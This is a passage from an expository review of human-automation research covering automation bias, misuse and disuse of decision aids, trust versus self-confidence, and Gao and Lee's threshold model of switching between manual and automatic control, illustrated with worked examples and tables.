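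Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributes such errors to lapses in attention. When a machine is repeatedly right, people gradually stop attending to the information behind its output, especially if other tasks compete for their attention. They may stop looking at the information, or look at it out of habit without processing it. Either lapse can lead to both omission and commission errors.

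Manzey and colleagues describe the process as two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis increases people's trust in the machine, so they put less effort into checking it. As long as the machine works, checking less does no harm, so they come to see it as safe. A failure has a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

To test this idea, the second experiment gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The effect on their behavior lasted longer. They went on to check 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among the other students. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, two of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

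The evidence for the first loop is weaker. If a run of correct diagnoses makes people careless, a longer run should produce more errors. But among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did after 20 correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but its direction was the opposite of what the theory predicts. A few hours in a laboratory may be too short to produce the complacency that develops over months on the job.

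Attention also can't explain all automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found the bias even when people had no other task competing for their attention, such as when they were only interpreting heart recordings. They also note that believing computers are superior strongly predicted obedience in an early study by Skitka's group, in which all the evidence was easy to see. Vigilance mattered more when evidence was harder to obtain. Deference to an authority may therefore be a cause of automation bias, even though only one of the 11 students in the last experiment clearly fits that description.

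We also can't estimate from any single figure in this research how often operators in general would follow a machine that is wrong. In earlier studies with the same kind of life-support simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Even with the same type of aid and no earlier failure, the share was 36% in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues and 20% in the second.

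### Can it be sensible not to check?

An operator who trusts a machine that is nearly always right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, but trusting it can still be a good policy. In the resin plant, a check was worthwhile only if failures were common or serious enough, and the same reasoning applies to these experiments.

The flight task gives this defense some support. A participant who obeyed the aid on every event would have responded correctly to 88 events out of 100. The average participant without an aid responded correctly to 84, so someone who could only obey the aid or only read the gauges would have done better to obey the aid.

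But participants could have used the aid and still checked it. If those with the aid had kept their high score on ordinary events and handled the other 12 events as well as the unaided group did, they would have scored about 95. They actually scored 89, barely more than they would have scored by always following the aid. They also didn't seem to benefit from the attention they saved, since they followed the moving target no better than the unaided group and found the task just as difficult. Checking more closely might still have had a downside, but the results show no benefit from checking less.

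In the life-support task, students did save effort sensibly in one way. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but still opened nearly all of the necessary ones. Someone who saw only the drop in checks might have called them complacent, but they were mostly cutting redundant work.

A student who cared only about saving repair time arguably should have accepted every diagnosis unchecked. The aid's first error came after 18 correct diagnoses, and a wrong repair order wasted at least 60 seconds. If one diagnosis in 19 is wrong and a wrong one wastes 60 seconds, a perfect check saves an average of about three seconds per fault. Opening and reading two to four displays probably takes longer than that. The conclusion changes if a mistake could endanger a crew's oxygen supply, and in any case the researchers had told the students to check.

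The students who had seen an early failure may also have checked more because they had better reason to, rather than because they were less biased. They knew that the aid had been wrong at least once in a short period, while the other students had only seen it succeed. The experiment doesn't show that the other students checked too little given what they knew.

None of these arguments justifies what 11 students did in the first experiment, when they opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Skipping a check at least saves time, but these students took the time to check and it didn't prevent their error.

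## How can one task produce both patterns?

Most of the studies described so far found only one of the two patterns, so differences between their tasks could explain the conflict. But around 2000, the psychologists Mary Dzindolet, Hall Beck, Linda Pierce and their colleagues found both patterns with a single task, in which students looked for soldiers in photographs with a computer's help.

### Finding soldiers in photographs

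The students viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, for about three quarters of a second each. About half showed a soldier in camouflage, who was sometimes easy to spot and sometimes hard. After each slide, the students said whether a soldier had been there and rated their confidence. They also had an automated aid, the "contrast detector," which the experimenters described as a program that scanned each picture for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one.

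In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students did this task, some without an aid. The others saw the detector's answer before giving their own, and knew that it was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They made errors on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The study treats the first figure as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and it found more misuse than disuse at all three levels of reliability.

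Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three more experiments with nearly 275 students. In two of them, students answered and rated their confidence before seeing the detector's answer. After the last slide, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The experimenters then offered $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Each student chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's.

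Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions over the detector's. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a similar 1999 experiment in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

This choice cost the students little. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the detector made 20. In ten random trials, she could expect to be right eight times and the detector nine times, so choosing herself would cost her an average of 50 cents in coupons. Even a small control premium could explain her choice.

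### The students' reasons

The students began with high expectations of the machine. In the same series of experiments, the researchers told some students that they would have the detector's help and others that they would see a previous participant's answers. Both groups knew that their aid was imperfect. On average, students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and the other person to make about 46. Guessing would produce about 100. These high expectations may have made the detector's actual errors more disappointing.

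The researchers also asked students to explain their choice in writing. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt obliged to rely on themselves. One student wanted the coupons to reflect their own performance because "it seems more 'fair' to me." Among students whose aid was another person, 44% gave such reasons, compared with 17% of those whose aid was the detector. Many students may have disliked profiting from someone else's work, and this evidently mattered less to them when a machine did the work.

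Another common reason students gave for relying on themselves was correct. Among those who had learned that they and their aid made about the same number of errors, 71% wrote that they wouldn't earn more by relying on the aid. These students lost no earnings by choosing themselves, so their choice wasn't disuse by the benchmark for rational reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that they chose themselves because it gave them an illusion of control. When two options pay the same, even a very slight preference for control is enough to decide between them.

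The students who knew the detector was better are harder to explain. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three mistakes behind bad choices. An operator may not realize she has a choice, she may misjudge how well each option would do, or she may knowingly pick the worse one. The experimenters had offered these students an explicit choice and told them both error totals. Unless the students doubted the totals, most of them must have knowingly picked the worse option.

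People sometimes overrule even a machine that is always right. *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015), a graduate thesis that Beck supervised, describes an experiment in which participants made simulated firing decisions like those soldiers face in combat. Some of them had advice from an error-free machine and could have avoided every error by following it. They made fewer errors than unaided participants, but they still made some. They also took longer over their wrong decisions than unaided participants did, which suggests that they were hesitating between the machine's answer and their own rather than just being careless.

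### Order of presentation

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal in the soldier experiments to the order in which the two answers appeared. Seeing the detector's answer first can lead to automation bias. People who have to answer first can't simply adopt the detector's answer, so whether they rely on the machine depends on other motives. The researchers call their evidence indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies with similar procedures.

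Besides order, the procedures differed in how students could use the detector. In the first, students made a new decision on every slide and could combine the detector's answer with what they had seen themselves. In the second, the detector's answer came too late to help with any slide, and students made one choice for all ten paid trials. A student who would have preferred to use the detector only on difficult slides had to accept all of its answers or none.

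This difference could produce both patterns without any effect of order. A student might think that the detector is useful but that her own eyes are slightly better. If she decides slide by slide, she would follow the detector whenever she is unsure, and it would sometimes lead her into an error. If she has to choose between its answers and her own for the whole set, she would choose her own every time. She would count as misusing the detector under the first procedure and disusing it under the second, although her opinion of it never changed.

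Students in the second procedure were also paid for correct decisions, whereas those in the first were only told to avoid both kinds of error. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people with more at stake to work harder at the task and depend less on the machine. But small rewards may not matter much. Cornelius offered participants zero, three or six credit points for correct decisions and found no significant effect.

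The two procedures also differed in feedback. In the first, students knew the detector's reliability from the start, while in the second, some of them learned at the end how many errors it had made. This difference probably doesn't explain the disuse, because feedback seems to increase reliance. In another experiment with the same task, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found that students relied on the detector more when they received feedback on its superior performance.

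### What the misuse rate measures

The order explanation also assumes that students in the first procedure relied on the detector too much. The error rates of 27% and 13% don't establish this, because a person who uses an imperfect aid sensibly will also make more errors when it is wrong. The gap does suggest that the detector influenced the students, though part of it could arise if the slides that fooled the detector were also harder for people.

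Suppose a student is sure about 120 of the 200 slides and always right about those. She can only guess on the other 80, so she makes 40 errors without help. She then gets a detector that is right 75% of the time, or wrong on 50 slides, and follows it only when she is unsure. If the detector's errors are equally common on easy and difficult slides, 20 of those 50 are slides she is unsure about, and she gets all 20 wrong. She makes no errors on the 150 slides where the detector is right.

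By the study's measure, this student has a misuse rate of 40% and a disuse rate of zero, even though she used the detector as well as anyone could. She cut her errors from 40 to 20, and the detector alone would have made 50.

The table shows the same test for the real students, with counts for 200 slides calculated as if the error rates of 27% and 13% applied to every group. The counts are only approximate, because those rates are averages across the three groups and the researchers also used the confidence ratings in their analysis.

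| Detector's reliability | Errors when it was wrong | Errors when it was right | Students' total errors | Detector's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 | 37.2 | 80 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 20 |

At 75% reliability, the students would have made 33 errors, compared with 50 if they had always followed the detector, so their own judgment helped. At 90%, they would have made about nine more errors than the detector, which they could have avoided by always agreeing with it. Failing to do so is disuse, even though the measure shows twice as much misuse as disuse. With these error rates, the students do worse than the detector whenever it is right more than about 85% of the time.

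The 60% group could still have misused the detector. If those students would have made only 30 errors on their own, using it led to seven more. To find out, we have to compare people who have an aid with people who don't. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, made this comparison in a task where participants detected aircraft on conflicting courses. Participants with an aid were more accurate than unaided participants when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. Whether such an aid does more good than harm depends on the size of both effects and on how often it is wrong.

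Some recent studies still measure misuse in much the same way. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of people looking for undersea threats, defines misuse as the share of the machine's wrong cues that a person accepts, and disuse as the share of its correct cues that they reject. It counts 0% on both as calibrated use. But a person could score 0% on both only if they could always tell which cues were wrong, in which case they wouldn't need the cues. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues complain that the field has no common definition of appropriate reliance and no agreed way to measure it.

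Researchers can partly improve the measure by asking people for a first answer and looking only at cases where the machine disagrees with it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people then switch to the AI's answer, separately for right and wrong advice. This excludes cases where people would have given the AI's answer anyway. But as with the older measure, we can't tell from this count alone whether people switched too often.

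### Underusing an aid that answers first

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) used a stricter test, comparing people's performance with what they could have achieved by combining their own judgment with the aid's in various ways. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. The split was only about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. On some trials, an aid gave its answer before the image appeared. Participants knew it was right 93% of the time.

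With the aid, participants' accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%. They would have reached 93% by copying it, and more by optimally combining its judgment with their own. They therefore underused an aid whose answer they saw first, whereas the order explanation predicts the opposite. They also received feedback after every trial, and in the third experiment they gained or lost points for each answer, but this barely changed the results.

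These participants would probably have counted as misusers by the older measure, because their answers shifted toward the aid's, which normally leads to more errors when an aid is wrong. But their answers didn't shift far enough to get the full benefit when the aid was right. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, so participants could have followed it more closely when the number was high. Participants who saw this number did no better than those who saw only the aid's answer.

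The quality of the aid matters too. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, produced both patterns with the same task, order and payoff. They asked 80 students to pick out faulty products by the length of bars in a picture. Students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a small cash lottery. After working alone, they got an aid that gave its recommendation one second after the picture appeared. Half had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had one that was worse.

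Wiczorek and Meyer report a statistical measure of how well people told good products from faulty ones. Converted into approximate percentages of correct decisions, students scored 81% when they worked alone. Their results with an aid were as follows:

| Aid | Aid alone | Students with the aid, no feedback | Students with the aid and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 90% | 84% | 89% |
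| Worse than the students | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students who had the better aid did not perform significantly better than students working alone, although they would have gained by copying it. Students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they followed some of its advice and did slightly worse than they had without it. Feedback on each decision largely corrected the disuse of the better aid but had no effect on the misuse of the worse one.

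Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork. They feel they ought to use an aid someone has given them, and also to contribute something themselves. Students relied more on the better aid than on the worse one, but the difference was too small. If people give most aids a moderate weight, they will give too little to a very good one and too much to a poor one. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, found that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful, which fits this account.

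Teamwork doesn't explain the choices in the coupon experiments, because students couldn't combine their answers with the detector's. Their investment in their own performance may have mattered more. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*. They told participants how many errors the participants and an automated device had made. Some participants then chose between the device and their own performance, and others chose between the device and another person. Those who chose between the device and their own performance showed more disuse and less misuse. Beck and colleagues call the unwillingness to use a competing machine a "John Henry effect," after the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

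### A cleaner comparison

A fair test of order would use the same slides, the same detector and the same payment for everyone. Two equal groups would see the detector's answer before giving their final answer on each slide, but one group would have to commit to an answer of their own before seeing it. A third group would work without the detector. The researchers would then compare each group's total errors with the number it would have made by always following the detector. To separate order from the type of choice, they could also ask some people in each group to bet on themselves or the detector for a whole set of slides.

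Researchers have since run parts of this comparison. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calls advice "concurrent" if it appears with the problem and "sequential" if it appears only after the person has made an independent decision. Bartlett and McCarley cite *Age and automation interact to influence performance* (Weigmann, McCarley and colleagues, 2006), a study of simulated luggage screening, as evidence that people depend on automation to a similar degree whether its cue comes before or after the image. A cue that follows the image is slightly different from sequential advice, because the person may not have decided yet when she sees it.

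A randomized experiment with trainee teachers comes closer. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, participants chose a teaching plan and a rationale for it. Some had to judge the case before they saw an AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation first. Judging first helped mainly when the recommendation was wrong, because it made participants less likely to repeat it. Those who saw a wrong recommendation first did worse than people without AI. When the recommendation was right, both groups did better than people without AI.

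This supports half of the order explanation. Seeing the machine's answer first made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong. But answering first doesn't seem to have made them reject good advice, so order alone may not explain why some students bet against the contrast detector.

*First Impressions* (2026) found a stronger effect of order with AI summaries of user reviews. The summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews, and often changed no opinions when they came after. People who ignored a late summary weren't necessarily underusing the AI, though, since it may have added little to the reviews they had just read.

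## What decides whether an operator chooses manual or automatic control?

In the experiments with photographs and dots, a participant's answer had no effect on the next picture, but a plant operator's decisions depend on each other. When she switches off a controller, she may stop seeing how well it works, and she starts learning how well she does without it. Both can affect whether she switches it on again. Researchers have studied such choices in simulated plants that people can run by hand or leave to automatic controllers.

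*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurization plant, where operators could leave a pump on automatic or control it themselves. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it and to work by hand when they didn't. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and it fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that didn't harm the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators also watched the automation less when they trusted it more.

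Later studies have not confirmed all of this work. In Muir and Moray's account, trust rests first on faith in the machine, later on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant, repeated the experiment with 12 students, and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's replication database lists one replication, published in 2021, and rates it as failed. Jieun Lee's main objection concerns how trust develops, not whether people use the automation they trust.

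### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator may trust a controller and still believe that she can do better by hand, so John Lee asked people about both their trust and their self-confidence. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), his doctoral dissertation under Moray, describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Lee and Moray published related papers in 1992 and 1994.

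The plant had three subsystems: a pump for the juice, a pump for the steam that heated it, and a heater. Each had an automatic controller, and operators could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. The experimenters introduced faults, some brief and some continuous. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

A fault affected operators' trust over several trials. Whether operators chose manual or automatic control depended on how their trust in the automation compared with their self-confidence. An operator who rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 4 would be more likely to use the automation than one who rates them at 8 and 9, even though the second operator trusts it more.

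People also leaned consistently toward one mode, and these leanings matched their general attitudes toward automation. Lee combined the leanings with trust and self-confidence in a time-series model, which takes account of what happened on earlier trials. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used each controller. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results.

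### How much of this is persistence?

The percentages cover everything in the model, not only attitudes, so they are not strong evidence that attitudes drive the choice of mode. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that the use of automatic control also depended on how much the operator had used it before. Operators seldom engaged the automation for only part of a trial.

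People who rarely change modes are easy to predict. For example, an operator might leave a controller on automatic for 15 trials and then work by hand for 15. We can predict that she will do the same as last time, without knowing anything about her trust or self-confidence. This rule makes one error in the 29 trials after the first and explains 86% of the variance in her use of automatic control. If she switches twice, after trials 10 and 20, it still explains 69%.

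Attitudes may still matter, because the rule misses every switch, and a theory of choice should explain the switches. A stricter test would measure how well trust and self-confidence predict the trials on which people change modes, which an overall percentage doesn't show. Persistence may also be sensible, since switching takes effort and the benchmark for rational reliance takes that effort into account.

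### A model with a threshold

Gao and Lee built persistence into a model of how operators decide. They started from decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and each moment of attention pushes her preference toward one option or the other. She chooses an option once her preference for it passes a threshold.

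In Gao and Lee's example, an operator who relies on automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and earns 500 if the fault affects manual control. Manual control earns her 200 in the first case and loses her 200 in the second. Whenever she thinks about a fault in one mode, the other looks better by 700 points.

The original theory covers a single decision. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions, each of which affects what the operator learns before the next. At every time step *n*, she updates her beliefs about how capable the automation is and how capable she is herself. The same pair of equations applies to both:

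*B*<sub>C</sub>(*n*) = *B*<sub>C</sub>(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*<sub>1</sub>) × (*C*(*n* − 1) − *B*<sub>C</sub>(*n* − 1)), if *INF*<sub>C</sub> = 1

*B*<sub>C</sub>(*n*) = *B*<sub>C</sub>(*n* − 1) + (1/*b*<sub>0</sub>) × (*B*<sub>Cini</sub> − *B*<sub>C</sub>(*n* − 1)), if *INF*<sub>C</sub> = 0

Here *C* is the true capability, *B*<sub>C</sub> is the operator's belief about it, and *B*<sub>Cini</sub> is her initial belief. When she has information about the capability, *INF*<sub>C</sub> is 1 and her belief moves a fraction 1/*b*<sub>1</sub> of the way toward *C*, so *b*<sub>1</sub> = 1 represents a perfectly clear display and larger values represent less clear ones. When she has no information, *INF*<sub>C</sub> is 0 and her belief moves a fraction 1/*b*<sub>0</sub> of the way back toward her initial belief.

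Her beliefs about the automation (*B*<sub>CA</sub>) and about her manual control (*B*<sub>CM</sub>) then change her trust, *T*, and her self-confidence, *SC*:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*<sub>CA</sub>(*n*) + *ε*(*n*)

*SC*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *SC*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*<sub>CM</sub>(*n*) + *ε*(*n*)

The number *s* determines how quickly these attitudes follow the beliefs. At 0 they ignore the beliefs, and at 1 they follow them immediately. The term *ε* is random variation with an average of zero and a variance of *σ*². The operator's preference for automation, *P*, is the difference between the two attitudes:

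*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*)

The operator switches from automatic to manual control when her preference, *P*, falls below −*θ*, and back to automatic when *P* rises above *θ*. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode. Gao and Lee call the starting value of the preference *z*, and a positive *z* means she initially leans toward automation.

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1. The automation starts at 1 and the operator's manual control at 0.7. She judges both correctly, so her preference is 0.3, the starting value Gao and Lee used. The other settings, *s* = 0.5, *b*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *θ* = 0.27, are also theirs. At step 0, a fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2.

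At step 1, her belief about the automation moves halfway from 1 to 0.2, which is 0.6. Her trust moves halfway from 1 to that new belief, which is 0.8. Her self-confidence is still 0.7, so her preference falls to 0.1. Without the random term, the run continues like this:

| Step | Belief about automation | Trust | Self-confidence | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Automatic |
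| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.35 | Manual |

The operator would have done better by hand as soon as the fault began. She starts to prefer manual control at step 2 but doesn't take over until step 4. Researchers call this kind of delay inertia. In the model, part of it arises because her belief lags behind the facts and her trust lags behind her belief. The rest comes from the threshold, which keeps her from switching when she only slightly prefers the other mode.

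### What operators learn about the mode they aren't using

The operator's self-confidence stayed at 0.7 because she learned nothing new about her manual control while the automation was on. Gao and Lee assume that people can judge their manual control only by using it. Whether they can judge automation without using it depends on the type. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar works even when she doesn't act on its information, but someone who sorts papers by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's sorting function.

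This difference matters after a repair. Suppose the automation in the example returns to full capability just as the operator takes over at step 4. If she can watch it while working by hand, her preference passes the upper threshold at step 11, seven steps after the repair.

If the operator can't watch the automation while she is in manual control, her belief about it only drifts back toward her first impression. With Gao and Lee's value of *b*<sub>0</sub> = 50, she needs about 160 steps to switch back to automatic control. She would switch back just as soon if nobody had repaired the automation, because her belief doesn't depend on its actual condition.

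When she switches back depends heavily on *b*<sub>0</sub>. If it is 1, she returns to her first impression immediately and switches back after five steps, sooner than if she had been able to watch the automation recover. If it is extremely large, her low opinion hardly changes and she may never switch back. Gao and Lee tried values of 1, 50 and 10<sup>10</sup> on data from a real experiment. Using 50 improved the fit by 5% in one of four conditions and made no difference in the other three, so we can learn little from those data about what people come to believe about a mode they can't observe.

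The distinction between the two types of automation could still explain some conflicting results. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust didn't fully recover after the automatic control of a pump improved. In two other studies from the early 1990s, participants returned to automation as soon as it recovered. Gao and Lee suggest that participants in those studies may have been able to see how well the automation was working even when they weren't using it.

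### Where the inertia comes from

In the experiment that Gao and Lee used, 24 participants ran a simulated orange juice plant in four-minute trials. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Over series of ten trials, either the automatic or the manual control developed faults that got steadily worse.

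The model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in how people divided their time between manual and automatic control. But Gao and Lee chose its settings partly by searching for a good fit to these same data, so the figures don't show how well it would predict a new experiment. They call for tests on other tasks.

They also changed one setting at a time to see how the fit suffered. In the condition with the best fit, the results were as follows:

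| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Beliefs follow the facts immediately (*b*<sub>1</sub> = 1) | 80% |
| Attitudes follow beliefs immediately (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| No threshold (*θ* = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (*θ* = 0.7) | 4% |

Removing either of the two delays in people's attitudes barely changes the model's fit, but removing the threshold ruins it. Without a threshold, the simulated operators keep switching modes within a trial, whereas the real participants almost always stayed in one mode for a whole trial. The model therefore describes people's use of the two modes well mainly because it includes their reluctance to switch. Slow changes in trust contribute little to the fit, although people's trust ratings did change slowly.

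This reluctance required action, because every trial began in automatic mode and people who kept working by hand had to switch the automation off each time.

### Task difficulty and voluntary use

If people compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence, a harder task should make them use automation more only if it lowers their self-confidence. Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), offers a way to check this. In the first of its three experiments, 155 students matched package barcodes while also dispatching trucks as soon as they were full. They could turn on an alert for full trucks, and the alert worked correctly 13 times out of 15.

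Making the barcodes harder to tell apart lowered matching accuracy from 93% to 81%, and people dispatched fewer trucks on time. But their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand and their use of the alert barely changed. People who never turned the alert on had much more self-confidence than trust in the alert, and this gap was smallest among those who always used it.

In the third experiment, 90 people recruited online tried to work out which ship on a screen was following theirs. They could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. This time, the harder versions did lower people's self-confidence, and their use of the aid rose. The accuracy figures cover trials with and without the aid, and people rated trust and self-confidence on a five-point scale:

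| Other ships on the screen | Accuracy | Use of the aid | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 45% | −0.11 |
| 15 | 56% | 78% | 0.97 |
| 28 | 49% | 83% | 1.18 |

Trust hardly changed, so most of the shift came from falling self-confidence. These averages fit Lee and Moray's account well, but individual choices fit it less well. Use of the automation correlated at 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence, so this difference explained only about 10% of the variance in use. With just two ships on the screen, the correlation was small and not significant.

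That 10% isn't directly comparable with the 61% to 87% in Lee's dissertation, because Lee followed the same people over many trials and accounted for their earlier choices and stable leanings, which Patton's correlation leaves out. Still, we would expect a gap this large if persistence and personal leanings explained much of Lee's result.

A difference between two ratings is also noisy, because it contains the errors of both. Patton tried to avoid this by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers predicted use slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.24.

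Other results suggest that trust and self-confidence aren't the only factors. The number of ships predicted use of the aid even after Patton accounted for both. In the truck experiment, people who had first done the task by hand were more likely to turn on the alert than people who had started with it, although the two groups didn't differ in trust minus self-confidence. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert more obvious.

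People who most needed help weren't especially likely to take it. In Patton's second experiment, which also used the ship task, people's accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation with their later use of it. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about what people believe, but it means self-confidence can be a poor guide to who should use the automation.

Patton's participants rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing whether to use the automation. Some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice, and those who used the automation had also seen more of it. We therefore can't infer from the correlation how much the attitudes influenced the decision.

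### Attitudes measured before use

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) avoided this problem by measuring trust before participants used the automated help. The 160 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. After a first round without help, they saw examples of a simulated face recognition system's decisions and learned that it was right 95% of the time. They then rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves, and did a second round with the system's answers on the screen.

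Trust minus self-confidence correlated at 0.32 with improvement, measured as the share of a person's initial errors that the system helped to eliminate. Patton's ship experiment produced the same figure, but Patton recorded whether people turned on an aid, while everyone in the face experiment saw the system's answers and could accept or overrule each one. Someone who started with many errors could also improve without following the system more often, if she chose better when overruling it.

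Participants averaged 82% correct without the system and 91% with it. They would have done better by accepting all of its answers, which were 95% correct. Even those who said they trusted the system scored below 95%. On average, people rated their trust in the system at 7.5 out of 10 and their confidence in themselves at 5.9. If they had left the task to the system whenever they trusted it more than themselves, most would have accepted every answer.

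Before the second round, 127 of the 160 participants predicted that they would score below 95%, the system's stated accuracy, even with its help. They may have doubted that figure or felt that they should contribute their own judgment. Either could be true of people who trusted the system more than they trusted themselves.

### Stated trust and use in flight tasks

Trust on its own is often a weaker predictor. It correlated with use of the automation at 0.71 in the second of Muir and Moray's experiments, but the average correlation was only 0.13 in Patton's review of studies that measured both trust and dependence on automation. However, Drzakowski found that trust had a significant positive effect in a simulated airport security task, where 253 students could choose to use an automatic luggage screener.

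A US Army report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), found no such effect among military aviators. Seventeen aviators did four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could automate any task at any time, and the computer also suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

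The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before starting, and another about their trust in this system after each of four five-minute trials. The two sets of answers partly agreed, but neither predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on by themselves, or whether they followed the computer's suggestions. The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

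The type of task mattered much more. Aviators turned on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to follow the computer's suggestions when they reported a higher workload.

Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires about trust are not enough to predict what aviators will do. Their results support that conclusion for this setting but don't test Lee and Moray's theory, because the aviators never rated their self-confidence. If the aviators felt less able to track a target than to answer the radio while handling their other tasks, the theory could explain why they automated tracking but not the radio.

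The trust questionnaires also covered the automation as a whole, and a single rating can't explain why the same person automates one task and not another. Muir and Moray had found that people's distrust of one component didn't extend to independent ones. With only 17 aviators, the study could have missed a real difference between people with high and low trust. The aviators also had four tasks to manage in each five-minute trial, so they may have struggled to notice whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable.

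### One mechanism, two patterns

If Gao and Lee's model is roughly right, the same attitudes can lead to both disuse and misuse. Suppose one operator is working by hand and another is using the controller, and both rate their trust in it at 0.8 and their self-confidence at 0.7. Their preference of 0.1 (trust minus self-confidence) lies between the thresholds of −0.27 and 0.27, so each stays in her current mode. The first operator disuses the controller if it is the better option, and the second misuses it if manual control is better.

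Either mistake can last if the operator never tries the other mode. An operator who underrates her manual skill may leave a mediocre controller on without learning that she could do better, and one who got a poor first impression of a good controller may keep working by hand. A short period in the other mode could correct either belief. Bainbridge's proposal of some hands-on control in every shift would therefore keep operators' self-confidence realistic as well as maintain their skills.

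Comparing trust with self-confidence can't explain every case, though. Some students in Manzey and colleagues' study opened all the necessary readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis, which was a problem with attention. The model also doesn't easily explain why some students in the soldier experiments bet on themselves even though they knew that the detector had made far fewer errors. Their trust in the detector should have been well above their self-confidence.

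In Gao and Lee's model, a leaning toward manual work affects the operator's starting attitudes and initial beliefs, then fades as she gets information about both modes. But the leanings in Lee's experiments were stable, and some people in the betting experiments paid the control premium despite their own estimates. One could represent a lasting leaning by subtracting a constant from *P*. An operator with a large enough constant would keep working by hand even after learning that the machine was better.

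## Which working conditions favour each pattern?

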